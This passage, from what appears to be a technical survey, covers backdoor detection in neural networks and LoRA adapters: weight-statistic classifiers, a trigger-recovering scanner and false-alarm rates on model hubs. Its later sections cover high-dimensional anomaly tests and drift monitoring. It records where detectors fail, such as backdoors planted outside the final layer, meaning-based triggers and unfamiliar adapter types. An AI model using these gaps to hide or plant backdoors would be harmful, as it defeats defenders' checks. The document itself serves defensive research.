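An attacker can plant a backdoor without changing the final layer. Yu and colleagues trained clean models, froze their final layers and then planted backdoors in the earlier layers. The detector caught only 12% of these models on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs. The attack reduced the models' ordinary accuracy by between two and three percentage points and made the triggers work slightly less often.

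#### Pre-trained models

Data-free detectors, which need no clean examples, may also do badly on models that people download. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026), a paper at the USENIX Security conference, tested them on more than 30,000 models. Existing detectors failed on most of the pre-trained models, a type that earlier evaluations had rarely included. Improving the detectors helped but left serious gaps. The researchers also built a detector that uses convergence speed as an additional signal. It outperformed the existing methods, though they say some problems remain unsolved.

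### Checking small add-ons to language models

People often share a fine-tuned language model as a LoRA adapter, a small file of weight changes for a base model that users already have. For each weight matrix that it changes, the file holds two narrow matrices, A and B, and the change is

ΔW = BA

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. A rank-16 adapter stores its change to that matrix in about 131,000 numbers.

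An adapter is easier to inspect than a full model because it is already a weight difference, so nobody has to subtract the base model. It also has far fewer weights that could contain a backdoor. As with WeightWatch, this inspection would miss a backdoor in the base model.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, examined the four attention matrices in one late layer. For each, they computed five statistics of the change:

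- the largest singular value
- the Frobenius norm
- the largest singular value's share of the total
- the entropy of the singular values
- the kurtosis of the individual weight changes

The detector is a logistic regression classifier trained on the resulting 20 numbers. For each of three model families with 2 to 3 billion parameters, it was set up using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested on 50 of each. It classified all 300 test adapters correctly.

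The test adapters were new, but the backdoored ones used the same two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:", and the same range of poisoning rates as those used to develop the detector. The clean test adapters also came from datasets already used in its development. Even with no false alarms among 50 clean adapters, the true false-positive rate for a model family could be as high as about 6%.

The statistic that best identified backdoors also varied by model. Kurtosis worked best on Llama, with an average AUROC of 0.98, but reached only 0.83 on Qwen. The Frobenius norm was the weakest on all three models, at 0.57 to 0.61. However, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple norm statistics perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters in its collection. That study combined measurements from 196 matrices across a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model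 instead of using a single layer, which may explain part of the difference. The two collections also came from different training set-ups, and a detector may learn patterns specific to how a particular set of backdoors was made.

#### What happens on unfamiliar adapters

In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) tested this directly with a public library of 13,300 adapters. Their detector computes 16 statistics for each attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, and uses logistic regression. In the main tests, on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, they left one kind of adapter out of the training data and tested the detector on that kind.

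| What was new to the detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Only the individual adapters | 0.999 |
| The attack, for four attacks on a news classification task | 0.88–0.998 |
| The rank, for nine ranks from 8 to 2,048 | 0.96–1.00 |
| The fine-tuning method, for LoRA and three close variants | 0.99–1.00 |
| An attack in a different style, called Alpaca | 0.64 |
| AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training | 0.26 |

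The detector handled many changes well, but the last two results would make it unsafe to use on an arbitrary upload. A random clean AdaLoRA adapter scored higher than a random backdoored one about 74% of the time, so an operator who investigated the highest scores first would mostly have examined clean adapters. Reversing the ranking would fix this case, but the operator would need labelled AdaLoRA adapters to know the ranking was backwards.

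Pitzalis and colleagues also tested an earlier version of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector, which used five statistics instead of 20. Its average AUROC on unseen attacks was 0.48, about the same as guessing. Even when it had trained on the attack being tested, its AUROC was only 0.41 to 0.64 for three of the four attacks. The five statistics therefore seem to have carried little information about these backdoors. The 20-statistic version might do better, but the library contains only two of the four attention matrices it needs.

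Detection also depends on how the attacker trains the backdoor. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues varied how intensely they trained models on poisoned data. This strongly affected the success of both classifiers and trigger inversion, and backdoors were harder to detect when training was either more aggressive or more conservative than usual. Standard benchmarks could therefore make detectors look more reliable than they are.

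### Finding the trigger by running the model

The scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 also needs no trusted predecessor, but it runs the model and tries to recover the trigger itself. It relies on a language model's tendency to memorise some of its training text. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

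1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it chooses each token.
2. Group similar outputs and find strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Place pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts and measure how the model reacts.
4. Rank the pieces by how closely the reaction matches that of a known backdoor.

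The third step looks for three signs of a backdoor. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the ordinary prompt give little attention to the trigger, as if the model were processing the two separately. The output also becomes less random, because the trigger pushes the model toward the attacker's chosen response, and it differs sharply from the output without the trigger. The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of it can activate the backdoor. In one 270-million-parameter model, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

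AI News reports that the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21%. In a harder test, the backdoor made models write insecure code, which can take many forms. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner recovered a working trigger from most of six such models. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

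The scanner may do worse when the trigger is a meaning, because there may be no fixed string to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responded to messages expressing an obsession with a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 short texts from the model. Only one was related to the backdoor, and even that one would not have activated it. They tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step, but the later steps can't find a recurring string that the first step never produced.

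When the scanner succeeds, it gives an investigator much better evidence than a weight classifier can, because the investigator can type in the suspected trigger and see what the model does. A classifier gives only a probability, with no indication of what the backdoor might be.

### What an alarm means on a public model hub

Suppose a hub receives 100,000 uploads, 1 in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of those. It will find 90 of the 100 backdoored uploads. The number of false alarms depends on its false positive rate on the 99,900 clean ones.

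| False-positive rate | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 10,989 | 90 | 0.8% |
| 4.2% | 4,196 | 90 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 999 | 90 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 47% |

The first rate is about what Yu and colleagues measured for the row-sum test, and the same as in Hurtado's audit of models that no longer refuse. At that rate, a reviewer would examine about 123 flagged uploads for each bad one found. Even at 0.1%, slightly more than half of the alarms would be false.

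To be 95% confident that a detector's false-alarm rate is no higher than 0.1%, a developer would need to test about 3,000 clean models without a single false alarm. The larger of Yu and colleagues' benchmarks had 382 clean models, and the scanner's reported test had 13. The developer's clean models would also have to resemble the hub's uploads, which vary in architecture and fine-tuning method.

A hub could run a fast test on every upload and a slower one on those it flags. Reese and colleagues suggest screening models by their weights and then using trigger inversion to verify the results. If the first test had a false-positive rate of 11%, it would send 11,079 uploads to the second. If the second test caught 90% of the bad uploads among these and flagged 1% of the good ones, it would leave 81 correct alarms and about 110 false ones, so 42% of its alarms would be correct. This assumes the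 two tests make independent mistakes, but natural Trojans, accidental weaknesses that behave like backdoors, could set off both.

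## Why do these tests weaken in high dimensions?

Measuring more features can weaken a test. Each new feature can expose a kind of fault that the others miss, but it also adds ordinary variation that can mask a fault. Part of the resulting loss of detection power comes from estimating the reference profile from too few samples, and more samples would fix it. The rest would remain even with a perfect profile. Both problems may have contributed to the TrojAI detectors' poorer results on larger models.

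### Estimated variances spread out

The covariance matrix of 500 features has 125,250 separate entries, and the engineer has to estimate all of them from n reference samples. Once the number of features, p, reaches n, the samples don't vary in at least one direction. The estimated variance in that direction is zero, so the estimated matrix has no inverse and T² can't be computed.

The estimates go wrong well before that point. Suppose that 500 independent features each have a true variance of 1, so that normal items vary equally in every direction. The engineer estimates the matrix from 1,000 samples and computes its eigenvalues, which are the variances along its main directions. All 500 should equal 1. According to the Marchenko-Pastur law, a result from the theory of large random matrices, they instead spread over a range from

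(1 − √(p/n))²  to  (1 + √(p/n))²

which here is 0.09 to 2.9. The spread arises because the main directions depend on the samples. The first is the direction in which these particular samples happen to vary most, and the last is the one in which they happen to vary least.

T² divides by these estimates, so it gives a deviation along the last direction almost 12 times the weight it should have, and one along the first direction only about a third of the weight it should have. The table shows how this affects the score of a new, normal item when n is 1,000 and the data follow a bell curve.

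| Features | Range of estimated variances (true value 1) | Average score with the true matrix | Average score with the estimated matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 to 1.21 | 10 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 0.47 to 1.73 | 100 | 111 |
| 500 | 0.09 to 2.91 | 500 | 1,004 |
| 900 | 0.003 to 3.80 | 900 | 9,184 |

With 100 features, the 99.9% chi-squared cutoff is 149, and about 1.8% of normal items exceed it instead of the expected 0.1%. With 500 features, the cutoff is 603, and almost every normal item exceeds it.

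The limit based on the F distribution corrects the false-positive rate, but the test still has less power than it would with the true covariance matrix. Bai and Saranadasa (1996), in *Effect of High Dimension*, derived a formula for the test's power when p and n are both large. The formula implies that estimating the matrix multiplies the signal from a given shift by √(1 − p/n). With 1,000 samples, that factor is 0.95 for 100 features, 0.71 for 500 and 0.32 for 900.

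### A threshold from 15 clean updates

MIST, which learns what a clean model update looks like, has far fewer samples. For a dataset with ten classes, it estimates a 10 by 10 covariance matrix from 15 simulated updates. It flags a real update that scores above 29.6, the 99.9% point of the chi-squared distribution with ten degrees of freedom.

If MIST used the estimated matrix without shrinkage, the correct limit for bell-shaped data would be

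[10 × 16 × 14 / (15 × 5)] × 26.9 ≈ 800

where 26.9 is the 99.9% point of the F distribution with 10 and 5 degrees of freedom. A clean update would score about 50 on average, and the chi-squared cutoff would flag 54% of clean updates.

Raising the cutoff to 800 would stop the false alarms, but the test would miss most poisoned updates. With the true covariance matrix, an update 4.4 standard deviations from the mean would score 29.6 on average. With the unshrunken estimate, an update would have to lie almost 13 standard deviations away to average 800. For the traffic-sign dataset, which has 43 classes, a matrix estimated from 15 updates would not be invertible. Pasini and colleagues therefore use the shrinkage method of Ledoit and Wolf.

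### What shrinkage repairs

Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, wanted an estimate that always has an inverse and whose inverse doesn't amplify the estimation error. They mix the estimated matrix S with a much simpler one:

S* = (1 − w)S + wvI

Here v is the average variance of the features, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The main directions stay the same, but each eigenvalue λ becomes (1 − w)λ + wv, which is closer to v. *Covariance Estimation* (2012) explains that S is right on average but unstable when samples are scarce, while the identity matrix is stable but may be badly wrong.

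The weight w is the one that minimises the expected squared error over all the entries of the matrix:

w = E / (E + B)

where E is the expected squared error of S, and B is the squared distance between the true matrix and vI. Both can be estimated from the samples, so the engineer has nothing to tune. Shrinkage is strongest when samples are few or when the features really are nearly uncorrelated with similar variances.

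In the example with 500 features, the simple matrix happens to be exactly right, so the ideal w is 1. Even a w of 0.5 would raise the smallest estimated variance from 0.09 to 0.54, so the most overweighted direction would count 1.8 times as much as it should instead of almost 12 times.

However, shrinkage makes the test less sensitive to broken relationships between features. In the earlier example, character and token counts had variances of 1.9 and 0.1 along their two main directions. With w at 0.6, these become 1.36 and 0.64. The batch with long documents but too few tokens then scores 8/0.64 = 12.5 instead of 80, so it no longer exceeds the 99.9% limit of 13.8.

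#### Adjusting each direction separately

Ledoit and Wolf's formula applies the same w to every eigenvalue. *Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices* (2012) reports that this achieves most of the possible improvement when p/n is large or the true eigenvalues are close together. In other cases, adjusting each eigenvalue separately can help.

*Spectrally Robust Covariance Shrinkage for Hotelling's $T^2$ in High Dimensions* (Robinson and Latimer, 2025) develops a method of this kind for testing a single new item. In simulations with 200 features and 300 reference samples, its advantage over other methods grew as the true variances became more unequal. Across the paper's experiments, it improved power by up to 50% at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

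But the method needs an assumption about where anomalies are likely to lie. One version assumes that every direction is equally likely, and another assumes that anomalies follow the same pattern as ordinary variation. A single suspicious item doesn't contain enough information to determine which is right. The choice mattered in a test on real data, where the task was to detect whether anyone was moving in a laboratory from 182 radio signal strengths. With 200 reference samples, several other methods beat the first version, while the second did about as well as the best of them or better.

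#### Why the threshold then needs calibration

After shrinkage, the scores of normal items follow neither the chi-squared distribution nor the F distribution. The correct limit depends on the true eigenvalues and on w, which varies between sets of samples. Robinson and Latimer say the distribution is delicate to work out, even for the simple kind of shrinkage.

The chi-squared cutoff can therefore be wrong in either direction. Suppose each pair of MIST's ten class distances has a correlation of 0.9, w is 0.5, and there is no sampling error. The correct 99.9% limit would then be about 21. The chi-squared cutoff of 29.6 would flag only about 0.01% of clean updates and miss some poisoned ones that a limit of 21 would catch. Without shrinkage, the same cutoff would flag 54% of clean updates. MIST raised no false alarms in its first test, which is consistent with an overly high cutoff but doesn't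 prove it.

As with data batches, the most reliable remedy is to set the limit using scores from clean updates that were not used to build the profile. If the limit is the highest of N such scores, a new clean update has a 1 in N + 1 chance of exceeding it. A false alarm rate of 0.1% therefore requires 999 extra updates, and for MIST, producing each one requires training a model and then fine-tuning it.

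Simulating the numbers takes much less computation than simulating the models. The engineer can draw 15 artificial rows from a bell curve with the shrunken covariance matrix, build a profile from them, score a sixteenth row, and repeat this many thousands of times. The limit set from these scores is only as accurate as the assumed bell curve and matrix. *Anomaly-aware summary statistic from data batches* (Grosso, 2024) takes a similar approach to a particle physics test, repeating the whole test on datasets that represent normal conditions. The chi-squared distribution is a good approximation for that test only if the reference sample is so large that its own random variation hardly matters.

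### Tests that leave out the inverse

Bai and Saranadasa proposed avoiding the inverse altogether. Their test starts from the squared distance between the batch mean and the reference mean:

M = ‖x̄ − μ‖² − (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) × (sum of the feature variances)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples in the two sets. The second term is what the squared distance would average if nothing had changed. Dividing M by an estimate of its standard deviation gives a score that approximately follows a bell curve for normal batches, even if the features themselves do not. The test also works when there are more features than samples.

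One simulation used samples of 25 and 20 items with 40 skewed, independent features, at a false-positive rate of about 5%. For one size of shift, T² detected the difference 11.8% of the time and the new test 87.0% of the time. With only four independent, bell-shaped features, T² detected a shift of the same standardised size 65% of the time and the new test 75%. Part of that smaller gap came from the new test's higher false-positive rate, which was 6.9% compared with 4.2% for T².

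Without the inverse, the test counts a deviation equally in every direction, however unusual it is. For character and token counts, the batches at (2, 2) and (2, −2) both have a squared distance of 8, so the test can't distinguish long documents from a broken tokenizer. The result also depends on the units. A feature measured in characters would count a million times as much as the same feature measured in thousands of characters. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues, 2015) describes a variant by Srivastava and Du that divides each feature by its own variance. This solves the problem of units but still ignores correlations.

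The theory also requires that no single direction account for too much of the total variation. This condition may fail for text, where document length can affect hundreds of features at once. Random variation in length would then hide smaller changes in everything else.

### One shifted feature among a thousand

Even with the true covariance matrix, adding up the evidence from many features can hide a large shift in one of them. Suppose there are 1,000 independent features, each with a variance of 1. A normal item's score is the sum of 1,000 squared deviations, with an average of 1,000 and a standard deviation of √2,000, or about 45. A shift of five standard deviations in one feature adds 25 to the average, which is only 0.56 of the score's standard deviation.

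An alternative is to flag the item if its largest deviation on any single feature exceeds a limit that accounts for the number of features. The table compares the two approaches for the same five-standard-deviation shift, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Features | Rise in the total score, in standard deviations | Caught by the total score | Caught by the largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6 | 87% | 96% |
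| 100 | 1.8 | 26% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 4% | 72% |
| 10,000 | 0.18 | 1.6% | 55% |

The largest deviation also becomes less useful as features are added, but far more slowly, because its limit rises only from 3.3 to 4.9 standard deviations between the first and last rows. Ramdas and colleagues mention work, such as a 2014 paper by Cai and others, on tests that can handle far more features than samples by assuming that only a few features have changed.

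That assumption can be wrong. To compare the tests on different faults, suppose the 1,000 features form 500 pairs, with a correlation of 0.9 within each pair, as for characters and tokens. Each feature has a variance of 1, and the engineer knows the true covariance matrix. The table gives the approximate chance of catching one altered item at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Change | T² | Squared distance without the inverse | Largest single deviation |
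|---|---|---|---|
| One pair moves apart, by +3 and −3 | 92% | 2% | 18% |
| One pair moves together, by +5 and +5 | 4% | 7% | 79% |
| Every feature rises by 0.4 | 31% | 58% | 3% |

T² is the only one of these tests that reliably detects the broken relationship. It does poorly on the other changes because they follow the usual correlations, which T² treats as normal variation. The largest-deviation test is best for detecting an extreme value in a single place, but it almost never detects a small change in everything. An engineer who doesn't know what to expect can run all three tests and divide the acceptable false-positive rate among them, which requires a somewhat higher threshold for each.

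### Fewer features, chosen in advance

Using fewer features reduces both estimation error and dilution. If the engineer can find ten directions that contain the whole five-standard-deviation shift, the shift raises the total score by 5.6 of the score's standard deviations instead of 0.56. Ten variances are also easy to estimate from 1,000 samples.

The choice of directions matters more than their number. Ten directions chosen at random from 1,000 would contain, on average, 1% of the squared shift. That would raise the score by 0.06 standard deviations, a tenth of the rise from using all 1,000 features.

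A trained model can supply better directions, as it did for the images marked with a single pixel. But those directions may not capture the property that has changed, such as the brightness of photographs from a faulty camera.

For MIST, Pasini and colleagues used histograms from only the last convolutional layer. In preliminary experiments, adding histograms from other layers consistently made detection worse, which they attribute to extra noise and less useful information. For a ten-class dataset, each extra layer would also have added ten features, with still only 15 updates to estimate them from. But having many features doesn't always ruin a test. MIST had its best results on traffic signs, where it used 43 features, probably because poisoning changed those models far more than clean updates did.

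### Kernel tests lose power too

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) doesn't require inverting a covariance matrix, and the error in estimating it from n examples shrinks as 1/√n regardless of the number of dimensions, d. But even an accurate estimate can be useless for detection if the true value is almost zero. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, argue that the dimension-independent error rate had misled people into thinking that the test itself works equally well in any number of dimensions.

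#### What counts as the same difference

Whether power falls depends on how the difference between the two distributions changes as dimensions are added. Suppose the reference data has a mean of 0 in every feature. The new data could have a mean of 1 in the first feature and 0 in the rest, or 1 in every feature. In the second case, each extra dimension adds evidence, so a test may seem to cope well with high dimensions only because the problem gets easier. Reddi and colleagues found that earlier experiments had used both set-ups without justifying the choice.

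They propose holding constant the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easy two distributions are to tell apart. For normal distributions whose coordinates are independent and have a variance of 1, the divergence is half the squared distance between the means. It stays at 0.5 in the first case regardless of the number of dimensions, but reaches 500 in the second with 1,000 dimensions.

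#### How the signal fades

With the divergence held constant, Reddi and colleagues show that MMD² for two such bell curves is approximately

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / [γ²(1 + 2/γ²)^(d/2 + 1)]

where γ is the kernel's width. A common rule sets γ to the median distance between examples, which grows in proportion to √d. If γ equals √d and the means are 1 apart, MMD² falls from about 0.03 in 10 dimensions to 0.0004 in 1,000. That is the slowest possible decline, in proportion to 1/d. With a kernel that is too narrow, MMD² shrinks exponentially.

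These tests weaken because features that haven't changed dominate the distances between examples. In 1,000 dimensions, two examples drawn from a standard normal distribution have an average squared distance of 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 89. A difference of 1 in one feature's mean adds only 1 to that average.

The median rule, the usual way to set the kernel width, does not always give the best width. For data from Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails than normal distributions, and a matching kernel, MMD² shrank exponentially with dimension d under the median rule but fell only as 1/d when the width was proportional to d. MMD² can also shrink faster for changes in variance than for changes in the mean. When one feature had a different variance, it fell as 1/d² under the median rule. In the experiments, power fell with dimension at every kernel width tested.

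A small MMD² would not matter if the random variation in its estimate shrank just as fast. The 2014 paper left a full analysis to later work, and Ramdas and colleagues supplied much of it the following year. When the two distributions differ only in their means, the signal falls as 1/d but the noise only as 1/√d, so the ratio between them falls as 1/√d. For n examples in each set and independent features with equal variances, the test's power is approximately

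Φ( −z√(d/(d + nΨ²)) + Ψ²/√(8d/n² + 8Ψ²/n) )

where Φ gives the probability below a point on the bell curve, Ψ is the distance between the means in standard deviations, and z is 1.645 for a false-positive rate of 5%. With 100 examples in each set and means one standard deviation apart, the formula gives:

| Dimensions | Power |
|---|---|
| 100 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 31% |
| 10,000 | 10% |

#### When the result applies

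The proof assumes that both distributions have the same covariance matrix, that a few directions do not account for most of the variance, and that the shift is fairly small. It also assumes a kernel wider than the median rule gives, although experiments suggested that the formula also holds at the median width. Heavily correlated features or very heavy tails could give different results.

Under the same conditions, tests designed to detect only differences in means have the same power as MMD. An engineer therefore loses no power by choosing MMD, which can also detect other kinds of change. Switching to one of the simpler tests would not avoid the loss of power in high dimensions. For independent features with equal variances, Ramdas and colleagues also prove that no test can do better against shifts in every possible direction.

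A test can be better at detecting shifts in some directions if it is worse at detecting shifts in others. In the 10,000-dimensional case, the entire shift is in one feature. The difference between the two sample means for that feature is about seven times its own standard deviation, and a test on the largest deviation would detect the shift 99% of the time. If the same total shift were spread evenly over all 10,000 features, that test would do hardly better than chance, while MMD's power would still be 10%.

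Distance-based tests can also miss some relationships. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) shows that, in high dimensions, one test of whether two large sets of features are related has no useful power if the relationship is nonlinear and leaves the individual features uncorrelated. For example, one feature might be high whenever another is either very high or very low.

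### What permutation thresholds can and cannot fix

Shuffling the new and reference examples together gives MMD a valid threshold in any number of dimensions, as long as the examples are exchangeable. The same procedure works for the squared distance without an inverse and for the largest deviation. It doesn't require knowing the distribution of normal scores, which is especially useful when features are correlated or have heavy tails, but it does require recomputing the statistic hundreds or thousands of times.

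But a correct threshold doesn't make the signal stronger. In the example above, shuffling would keep the false-positive rate at 5% in 10,000 dimensions, but the test would still miss about 90% of the shifted batches. To keep the same power when the number of dimensions rises a hundredfold, the engineer needs roughly ten times as many examples.

Getting more samples from a data batch may only require testing more of the documents that have already arrived, but for checkpoints, each extra sample requires training another model. With 15 clean updates and one real update to test, there are only 16 ways to choose which one to treat as new, so a permutation test can't achieve a false-positive rate below 1 in 16, or about 6%.

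## What happens when normal behaviour changes over time?

Collecting more reference samples usually means using older ones, which may no longer describe what is normal. A fixed profile of normal behaviour will eventually flag ordinary data as anomalous, but a profile that updates automatically can come to include damage or tampering as normal, especially if the change is gradual. Engineers can limit both problems by keeping one fixed reference and one that updates, or by adding up small deviations over time.

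### Why a profile goes stale

Some changes come from the outside world. Websites appear and disappear, people write about different things at different times of year, and sudden events can change the data within days. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of stock prices in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

Developers also change the data on purpose, as Arcee did when it moved Trinity Large toward code and mathematics. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues write in *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) that most language model developers now add special material late in training, such as high-quality mathematics or practice data for benchmarks.

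Training changes the readings even when the data stays the same. The loss falls quickly at first and then more slowly, and it often drops again near the end as the developer lowers the learning rate. Gradient norms usually shrink, and the weights move further from their starting values. A loss that is normal at step 1,000 could be a sign of serious damage at step 100,000.

### Four kinds of reference

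| Reference | What it catches | What it absorbs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: one trusted set, never updated | Any lasting change that grows large enough, fast or slow | Only faults that were already in the trusted set |
| Sliding window: the most recent steps or days | Sudden changes | Slow drift, and any change that outlasts the window |
| Weighted average: moves a little toward each new reading | Sudden changes | Slow drift, and lasting changes after a delay |
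| Stage-matched: the same point in an earlier run | Departures from the usual course of training | Anything that affected both runs, such as the same poisoned data |

A fixed reference keeps raising alarms after a legitimate change, so it works best with features that rarely change. Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko (2020), in *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems*, tested a fixed reference at the security company F-Secure. Over 40,000 computers sent daily summaries of which programs had started which others, and the company combined these into a model for spotting malicious activity. To keep poisoned summaries out of that model, the researchers built a detector from one week of June summaries and ran it unchanged from July to October.

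The detector flagged between 0.05% and 0.2% of the summaries each day, with no upward trend. The rate varied more during the summer holidays, when people used their computers less predictably. The researchers knew of no attacks in those months, so the result shows that false alarms stayed rare, but not whether the detector would still have caught poisoning.

### A shift that fades and a drift that never alarms

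A weighted average updates its reference μ after each reading x:

μ ← (1 − λ)μ + λx

where λ is the update weight, which was 3% in the gradient-clipping method ZClip.

Suppose readings normally average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, λ is 1%, and the monitor raises an alarm when a reading is more than 3 units above μ. For simplicity, this example ignores random variation and keeps the unit fixed.

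If the readings jump to 4 and stay there, the gap between reading and reference shrinks by 1% at each step. After 29 steps the gap is 4 × 0.99²⁹ = 2.99, and the alarms stop. With a sliding window of 128 steps as the reference, the alarms would stop after 32 steps. If the software also recalculated the standard deviation from that window, as Marin's did, they would stop after only six, because the shifted readings make the window more variable.

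Now suppose that the readings rise by d units per step. After n steps the gap is

(d / 0.01) × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

which approaches 100d but never exceeds it. With d at 0.0299 the gap stays below 2.99, so the monitor never raises an alarm, yet the readings move about 30 units in 1,000 steps.

Random variation would expose that drift, because about half of the readings would land above the limit. A slower drift could still go unnoticed. At 0.005 units per step, the readings move 5 units in 1,000 steps, but the reference ends up only half a unit behind the readings, and the alarm rate rises from 1.3 to about 6 per 1,000 readings.

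Leaving flagged readings out of the update would keep the alarm on after a sudden jump. It wouldn't help with slow drift, because few drifting readings are flagged.

#### Keeping a second, frozen reference

The simplest remedy is to also compare each reading with a frozen copy of the original reference. The faster drift then crosses the 3-unit limit at step 101 and the slower one at step 601. An alarm from both references suggests a sudden change, while an alarm from only the frozen one suggests a slow change or one that happened earlier.

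An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart compares the moving average itself with the frozen reference. This is more sensitive, because averaging removes most of the random variation. According to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the average's standard deviation settles at √(λ/(2 − λ)) times that of a single reading. With λ at 1%, this factor is 0.07, so a limit of three standard deviations is 0.21 units. Under the slower drift, the average would cross that limit at about step 110, when the readings had moved by just over half a unit.

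#### An experiment with gradual corruption

*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) tested gradual corruption on four simulated robots. Each robot had a model that predicted its next sensor readings, and detectors checked for unusual prediction errors. After 300 normal steps, Hong added a steadily growing error to the readings.

For each robot and detector, the detection rate jumped from almost 0% to almost 100% over a narrow range of drift speeds. Hong interprets this as slower drift blending into normal variation. However, the detectors compared errors with a fixed baseline and the episodes lasted only 1,000 steps, so some of the slower drifts might have set off an alarm in longer episodes.

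One fragile robot often fell over before any detector reacted. At one drift speed, it fell after 25 steps on average, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of data.

No detection method caught an error that rose and fell in a regular cycle, at any strength tested. Hong attributes this to positive and negative errors cancelling out, but the small size of the cyclic error may be part of the reason. At the same strength setting, the steady drift grew to 700 times the peak of the cycle by the end of an episode.

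### Comparing a run with an earlier one at the same stage

Training loss is supposed to change, so a frozen reference doesn't suit it. A smaller run of the same recipe can show how it should change. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) reports that loss curves from models of different sizes nearly coincide after rescaling. The remaining differences came mostly from the random seed rather than from model size.

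Bergsma and colleagues, at the chip company Cerebras, monitored a family of language models called Celerity by comparing their loss curves. They divided each run's loss by its final loss and plotted the result against the fraction of training completed. If a small model's loss 60% of the way through training was 1.10 times its final value, a larger model's loss at that point should also be about 1.10 times its final value. The curves match only if the runs have the same learning-rate schedule, the same number of training tokens per weight and matching optimizer settings.

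The final loss of an unfinished run is unknown, so the team chose the divisor that best aligned the new curve with the smallest model's curve between 25% and 50% of training. A fault already present in that stretch could distort the alignment, which would partly hide the fault.

In the original run of a 1.8-billion-parameter model, the smoothed loss began to rise only after 90% of training. But comparison with a 500-million-parameter model showed that the run had left its expected course at about 60%, when the job restarted on a different allocation of computers. The team tried different batch sizes and traced the problem to a numerical error in the code that computed the loss, which occurred only when the software split batches into pieces of certain sizes. After they fixed the code and restarted from before the divergence, the loss followed the reference closely.

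The smaller reference run needed only about 8% as much compute as the larger run, because compute grows roughly as the square of model size when the number of tokens per weight stays the same.

But a departure from the reference doesn't always mean a fault. Some of the larger Celerity models departed from it late in training because their loss on the training data improved more than expected, while their loss on held-out data remained as expected. The comparison may also be unreliable early in training. *Abra* (2026), which found the same pattern in six image-generating models, reports that their curves came together within the first 15% of training.

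### Adding up small deviations

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, detects a small lasting change by adding up evidence from many readings. If yₙ is the latest reading's distance from a frozen mean, in standard deviations, the test computes

Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + yₙ − k)

and raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit h. A second sum does the same for downward changes. The allowance k is subtracted at every step so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of lecture slides, explains that k should be half the shift that the engineer most wants to catch. This gives the shortest delay for a given rate of false alarms.

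With k at 0.5 and h at 5, and again ignoring random variation, the test detects the faster drift at step 35 and the slower one at step 145. The mean has to stay frozen because, if the test measured deviations from the moving reference, a drift of 0.005 units per step would never produce a gap larger than k, and the sum would stay at zero.

#### Fewer false alarms or a shorter delay

A monitor that runs continuously will eventually raise a false alarm, so engineers judge it by the average time until that happens and by the average delay before it detects a real change. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares three tests on independent, normally distributed readings. The first flags any reading more than three standard deviations from the mean. Another uses an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) that gives each new reading a weight of 20%.

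| Shift, in standard deviations | Single readings | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (steps to a false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

CUSUM and EWMA detect a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as tests that check each reading separately, and they raise fewer false alarms. Tests on single readings are slightly faster for large shifts, so engineers often run both kinds.

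One false alarm every 465 steps would still mean about 170 in a run of 80,000 steps. By a standard approximation, raising h from 5 to 10 increases the average time to a false alarm to about 70,000 steps. The delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation only doubles, to about 20 steps. Real training readings would probably cause more false alarms than this, because neighbouring steps can resemble each other and extreme values are common. A single harmless reading 11 standard deviations above the mean would push the sum past 10 by itself.

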